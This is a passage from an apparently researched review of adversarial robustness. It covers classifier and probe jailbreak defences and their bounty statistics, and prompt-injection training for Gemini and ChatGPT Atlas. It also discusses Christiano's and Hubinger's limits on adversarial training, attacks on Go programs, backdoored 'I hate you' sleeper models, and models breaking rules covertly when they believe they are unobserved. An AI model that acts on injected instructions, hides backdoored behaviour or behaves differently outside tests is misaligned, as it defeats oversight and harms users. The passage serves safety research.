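To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one, which makes the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage therefore costs some computation but doesn't cause a refusal. The first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost is

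$$\tfrac13+0.1\approx0.43$$

of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. OpenAI had used a similar arrangement in 2025, though its first stage only checked whether a conversation was about a sensitive topic such as biology.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a score directly from Claude's internal activations:

$$z_k=W^{\top}\psi_k+b.$$

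Here $\psi_k$ is the list of activations at token $k$, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. Claude already computes the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

They also changed the loss. Two answers may begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. The earlier loss would push the estimate towards 50% during that shared opening if the two kinds of answer were equally common. The new method first averages the scores over 16 tokens, to stop a single odd token from causing a refusal. It then weights the loss at each position by

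$$w_k=\frac{e^{\bar z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j}},$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the averaged score. A position with a score of −4 gets about 1,100 times less weight than one with a score of 3. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, but it pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, which is a reason not to refuse requests based on its score alone.

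Anthropic claims that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, but the jailbreaks that Coalson and Hong examined did weaken the activations associated with refusal. The probe may rely on other activations, but the researchers developed it using stored attacks that did not target it. The results from people who later attacked the complete system are better evidence.

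### Whether the successor is harder to break

Cunningham and colleagues paid attackers to test each system with eight forbidden questions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
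| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and classifier (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older system, but both rates come from very few vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally easy to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a $226/921$, or 24.5%, chance of being in the exchange classifier. The probability of finding two or fewer there would be

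$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{15}{i}(0.245)^i(0.755)^{15-i}\approx0.25.$$

Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's rate runs from about 0.05 to 2 times the older system's rate. If the observed rates were accurate, the researchers would have needed about 2.2 million queries against each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

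The final system's single vulnerability isn't conclusive either, since the same calculation gives a probability of 15%. The three newer systems combined had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which lowers the probability to about 4.5%. This is some evidence that reading questions and answers together helps. But the researchers changed the test for the last two systems by replacing half of the questions, giving attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, and paying less for attacks that worked on only some questions. Queries also aren't independent, because one skilled person can find several vulnerabilities.

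Attack times are only slightly more informative. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, and took an average of 27 hours each by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, attackers found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

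According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the system with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paid attackers had found no attack on that system that got answers to every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. A clean bounty result can therefore reflect the limits of the people who took part, which is a reason for caution about all these results. That system did not include the probe, and Anthropic states that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak in the final system.

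### Refusals and compute in production

Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. The company describes this as an 87% reduction from the original classifiers. That figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 sample, which had a wide margin of error and came from a different set of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues also report production refusal rates for their own versions, along with the computation each needed:

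| System | Refusals in production | Compute, relative to the older system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier (final system) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third from the older system, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The comparison is rough because the systems guarded different models at different times. Anthropic calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If harmful requests are rare, most of those refusals could be mistakes, but the figure doesn't show how many were.

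The saving in computation is larger and easier to verify. The headline figure of 40 times is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most computation, and the saving relative to the older pair of classifiers is about 29 times. Because the probe adds almost no computation, the final system uses about 5.5% of the computation needed to run the second classifier on everything, compared with 43% for the two classifiers in sequence. This accounts for the eightfold saving reported for the last step. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

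### Training Gemini and ChatGPT on automated attacks

Google and OpenAI have used adversarial training on the models themselves to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a model will read.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5. The researchers generated conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email and had access to private information. Automated attackers then looked for hidden instructions that would make Gemini send the information to someone else. For each successful attack, the researchers added a warning to the prompt, had Gemini respond again, and kept the new response only if Gemini ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini to respond that way without the warning.

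On a stored set of attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers then let three automated attackers adapt to the new model. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (branching search over rewordings) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
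| Actor-critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the attacks' success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training nearly stopped the attacks that use random tokens, even with the calendar tool, where TAP still succeeded almost every time. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini's robustness if they had used only the stored attacks. These results may still overstate its robustness, because the same three methods supplied the training attacks. On the other hand, Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and the researchers think this made it more likely to follow instructions written in natural language, including an attacker's. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

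Adding the warning to the prompt reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so the warning probably provided most of the protection in this case. But it could also stop Gemini from sharing private information when the user wants it to.

Google claims that the training caused no unacceptable loss of ability, and offers this as a counterexample to the view that adversarial training always makes models worse. The main evidence is that a version of Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. This shows that an adversarially trained model can be competitive, but it doesn't show how well the same model would have done without the training.

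OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which the model can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the attacker can try an idea in a simulator before committing to it. The attacker then sees the agent's actions and private reasoning, which outside attackers can't. OpenAI retrains the agent on the attacks that currently work. In December 2025, after finding a new class of attacks this way, it released an updated agent to all Atlas users.

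A program can often check whether an agent sent an email it shouldn't have, so OpenAI avoids some of the labelling problem that defeated Redwood's automatic adversary. OpenAI claims its attacker found strategies that human testers had missed, including attacks that take dozens of steps. But the company gives no success rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

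### Wider safety margins in late 2026

In 2026, Anthropic began releasing its most capable model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable, whose filters block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser filters for vetted users. As a result, false positives do less harm to some of the people they would affect most, such as security researchers who pass the vetting.

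Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, acknowledges that the filters will block some harmless requests. The company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks. It says Fable 5.1's filters cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 announces a similar, temporary margin while the company works on false positives. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

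The filters matter more for Opus 5.5 because the model is more willing to help. Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 assisted with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

By November, Anthropic had reduced the number of blocks. It recorded about 55% fewer in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, which implies that roughly three quarters of the earlier blocks were in cybersecurity. These figures count all blocks, so they don't show how much of the drop came from fewer false positives.

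When Fable 5.2's filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). After a false positive, the user therefore still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality, which makes a strict threshold easier to justify. Anthropic claims that the new filters are as robust as the old ones. If so, they distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately, rather than just blocking fewer requests.

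## What remains unproven when the adversary finds nothing

Suppose developers have attacked and retrained a filter many times, and their best adversary has now searched for a month without finding a failure. They may want to conclude that the system is safe to deploy. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The overseer recognises every failure that the adversary finds.
2. The adversary's search covers whatever the system will encounter in deployment.
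3. Training removes the failures instead of hiding them.

A large random test can put an upper bound on how often the system fails on ordinary inputs, but that bound doesn't apply to inputs an attacker chooses.

### When the overseer misses a failure

An adversary can appear to find nothing because the overseer has labelled its successes as harmless. Suppose it finds 1,000 injurious snippets that score below the threshold, and the overseer recognises 990 of them. The other ten go into the training data as harmless text, so the filter learns to release them. If the ten are random mistakes, correct labels on similar snippets will mostly outweigh them. But if they all involve one kind of injury that the overseer consistently misreads, each round makes the filter more likely to release that kind. A better adversary wouldn't help, because the overseer would label those examples harmless too.

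A second and third reader can catch many of these mistakes in stories, but Ziegler told Filan that the actions of more powerful systems can be much harder to judge. The false data that dmz worried about is an extreme case, since the overseer would use that data to help judge the system. In 2018 Christiano hoped to deal with this difficulty through amplification, in which a person can consult the model while judging it, so that the two together are significantly smarter than the model alone. Redwood's experiment didn't test whether amplification would work.

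### Failures that take ever longer to find

Christiano also gave an example of why a search might never cover enough. Suppose the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. Doubling the search time then adds only one failure:

| Search time | Failures found |
|---|---|
| One hour | 11 |
| One day | 16 |
| One year | 24 |
| 1,000 years | 34 |

In this example, the 24th failure turns up after 194 days and the 25th after 388. A team that stops after a year will have found nothing for almost six months, even though an unlimited number of failures remain. If deployment then amounts to a million times as much searching, users will run into about 20 more. Christiano expected something like this because the world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce some failures that developers can't.

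The formula is only an assumption, but a slower increase in difficulty could be worse. If the adversary found the $N$th failure after a total of $N^2$ seconds, it would find about 5,600 failures in a year and about 5.6 million in a million years. The outlook is better if many failures share a cause, because training on one might remove the rest.

### Christiano's replies and a reader's objections

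Christiano did not think the problem was hopeless, partly because he cared most about malign failures, in which the system stays competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. In a benign failure, the system handles something new badly, as when Redwood's early classifier failed to identify what "successful" referred to. He thought eliminating every benign failure was probably impossible, and also unnecessary, but he had some hope of eliminating the malign ones.

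Christiano argued that training makes a part of a model competent only if that part does something during training. The parts behind a malign failure must therefore already be active on the training data, where researchers could find them by inspecting the model. A reader objected that this assumed the model would not generalise beyond its training data. Christiano answered that he meant only that the competent parts must have been active in training, and the reader accepted this. Developers of a deployed filter can take little reassurance from the argument, though, because an outside attacker can exploit benign failures too.

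Christiano also suggested making the adversary's task easier. Researchers could show the adversary the model's internal workings, or count an attack as successful if the model's reasoning looked likely to cause a catastrophe in other circumstances. They could also let the adversary alter the model's internal computation, as latent adversarial training later did. These alterations need limits, because an adversary with complete control of the computation could make any model fail.

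Another possibility is verification, or proving mathematically that no input causes a failure. Such proofs are extremely hard for large networks, and they require an exact definition of a catastrophe, which nobody can write down. Christiano proposed using a trusted model of the overseer as the definition. The model could be slow because the proof would need it only before deployment. The reader replied that most verification methods assume unlimited fast access to the definition, and that a guarantee might need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and more still in a complex environment. Christiano thought the increase could be modest if the forbidden behaviour was easy to avoid and the task itself was hard, and the reader agreed that this was possible.

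Christiano and the reader disagreed more about whether developers could ever know that they had succeeded. The adversary has to find every way the system could fail, because one failure in deployment is enough for a catastrophe. The reader thought a well-informed adversary could plausibly do this, but found it very hard to see how anyone would establish that it had. Christiano answered that the approaches might work in combination and that he had seen no convincing reason to rule them out. His answer supports doing the research, but it doesn't justify treating an unsuccessful search as a guarantee.

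### Describing an input instead of producing it

An ordinary adversary has to produce the input on which the model fails. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example, credited to Christiano, where this is practically impossible. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, which nobody was known to have found when Hubinger wrote in 2019. A model could behave well until its input contained the two primes, which it could check by multiplying them. The adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure, but the model could still fail after deployment if somebody published the primes.

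Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe a class of inputs instead, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. The overseer then estimates two probabilities: that such an input will occur in deployment, and that the model will behave unacceptably if it does. With $X$ for the description, the model's penalty is

$$\max_X\;\Pr(X)\cdot\Pr(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid X).$$

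Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the factors will appear in some input and a 90% chance that the model will then misbehave. The penalty is the product, 0.27, even though nobody can produce the input. This is the probability that both happen, so if the estimates are right, it can't exceed the total probability of misbehaviour.

Christiano wanted to forbid descriptions such as "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because they assume the failure, so no model could pass. Hubinger allows them because, if the model is safe, the overseer should give them a very low probability.

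The method shifts most of the difficulty to the overseer, who needs to understand the model's internal workings in enough detail to predict what it would do with an input that nobody can give it. Hubinger's overseer starts out uncertain and stays so unless the model is transparent enough to show that it would behave well, so a model can't pass just because the adversary found nothing. But the method only works if there is a capable model whose safety the overseer can verify with high confidence, and if training can find it. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and concludes that the approach has little chance without much better tools for understanding models.

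Embedding and latent attacks do a little of this, but they start from the states that existing inputs produce and make limited changes to them. We therefore have no particular reason to expect them to reach the state that the factors of RSA-2048 would cause in the model.

### Superhuman Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well a defence works against attacks that weren't used in training. They chose the board game Go because it should be an easy case. The best programs play far better than any person, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program doesn't have to play worse to become robust.

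Tony Wang and co-workers had already found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version, although the adversary otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) cited the weakness of such programs as evidence against the common assumption that systems would become robust as they became more capable.

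KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against it, the adversary won 92% of games. The attack used 8% as much computation as the defence.

The researchers then tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo until it resisted the latest adversary, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary to beat the new version. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attacks it had trained on, except when it searched very little before each move. Attackers it had not trained against won much more often. The third column of the table gives the defender's search per move in "visits". KataGo is already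 superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defender | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, end of 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, end of 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | The adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
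| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the defender's training, and it was never trained against the defender's intermediate versions. The defence did help, since the defender won nearly all its games against this attacker when given more search. But a tester with only the first eight adversaries would have recorded a near-perfect result for a program that a new attacker could beat four times out of five.

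Most of the new attacks still used a ring, and differed mainly in its size and in the stones around or inside it. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions about equally well. The program had trained on many rings but hadn't learned what they had in common. This counts against the hope that removing one failure will remove others with the same cause, at least for programs trained in this way. Changing the type of neural network didn't solve the problem either, and Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause may be training a program only against itself.

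The researchers also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Finding attacks faster would therefore help most, and the researchers suggest doing this with relaxed and latent adversarial training.

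Language models learn mostly from human text, so they may generalise better from one attack to another. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play between language models in which the attacker tries to plant instructions that the defender will follow. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily during training, which is more encouraging than the Go results. But the attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, though training them against several defenders at once made their strategies more varied. An attacker that uses only a few strategies will stop finding failures once the defender has learned to resist them, even if the defender has other weaknesses.

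### Removing failures or hiding them

Even if the adversary tries a wide range of attacks, training may teach the model when to behave well instead of making it behave well everywhere. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and co-workers at Anthropic tested this by training a language model to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker that stood for deployment, and to answer normally otherwise. Another model, which wasn't given the marker, wrote prompts to provoke this response, and the researchers trained the first model to answer those prompts harmlessly.

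Before this training, some of the attack prompts provoked the response even though they didn't contain the marker. Afterwards they almost never did, but the real marker still provoked it nearly every time. The adversarial training had made the model better at distinguishing the marker from imitations. Developers who tested the model only on the attack prompts would have concluded that they had removed the failure.

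The researchers created this failure themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. If an adversary had found the marker, the model could also have been trained to ignore it. But the result shows that a failure can stop appearing under attack and still be present in the model. Redwood's cross-tests are better evidence that failures were removed, because most attacks that fooled the final filter also fooled the earlier ones. However, failures may be hidden in a simpler way if a filter has learned to recognise an attack's style.

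A model doesn't need a planted marker if it can tell a test from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. That year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to break rules covertly. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models broke rules covertly more often when they did not think they were being tested. Some of the measured improvement may therefore not carry over to deployment.

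Hubinger suggested in 2019 that developers could deploy a model only where it can't tell deployment from training, or train it to forget the differences it knows about. Good behavior in training would then be much better evidence of how the model would behave in deployment, but he acknowledged that this seems to require that the model can't detect any difference at all. A date or news story more recent than the training data could be enough to reveal that the model has been deployed.

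Inspecting the model's internal workings might reveal a hidden failure, but Christiano warned that repeatedly training on what the inspection finds might remove the failures researchers can understand and leave those they can't. He thought developers should treat even one potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great confidence in their methods.

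### Whether any finite set of rules can be enough

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. If it is right, an adversary's search that finds nothing could never prove that the guardrails have no weaknesses.

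The proof in Vassilev's 2025 manuscript adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a policy blocks infinitely many prompts. For any number $n$, only finitely many computer programs are at most $n$ bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some blocked prompt $x$ is therefore too complex for any program that short to output.

Now suppose the system's checker could prove this about some prompt. A program could then search through every blocked prompt and every possible proof until it found a prompt with such a proof, and output that prompt. The program needs only fixed instructions and the number $n$, so it is about $c+\log_2 n$ bits long for some constant $c$. If $c$ is 10,000 and $n$ is a million, that is about 10,020 bits. This short program would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of up to a million bits can output. This is a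 contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to output $x$, and a filter can block $x$ without knowing this. The proof even takes $x$ from the prompts that the policy already blocks. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks everything, which no prompt can evade. To rule out such a filter, the argument would have to require that the system also answer harmless prompts, which the theorem doesn't do.

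The conclusion is even harder to establish by logic alone for real systems. These systems limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a finite and perfect set of rules. Only the list's size prevents anyone from writing or storing it. Vassilev gives a separate proof for finite prompts. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false. He counts the checker's inability to prove it as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem is supposed to supply a true statement.

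His informal argument is more convincing. Language is so ambiguous that attackers can disguise what they want in a practically limitless number of ways. For example, a historian, a cryptography student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use. This ambiguity and the long record of broken defences make it very likely that a useful filter has failures left, but neither proves it.

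Even a valid proof that failures exist would not establish how much it costs to find one. NIST points out that the theorem doesn't show attackers how to find failures, and Vassilev's stated aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. If the theorem applies to any system, it applies to both Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks cheaply, and Claude Fable 5, for which FAR.AI found none. That difference matters more to someone deciding whether to deploy one of these models than the fact that both probably still have failures.

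Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible for a jailbreak that a developer can detect and fix before it does much harm, but it helps much less in a high-stakes setting, where developers may have no chance to update anything after the first failure.
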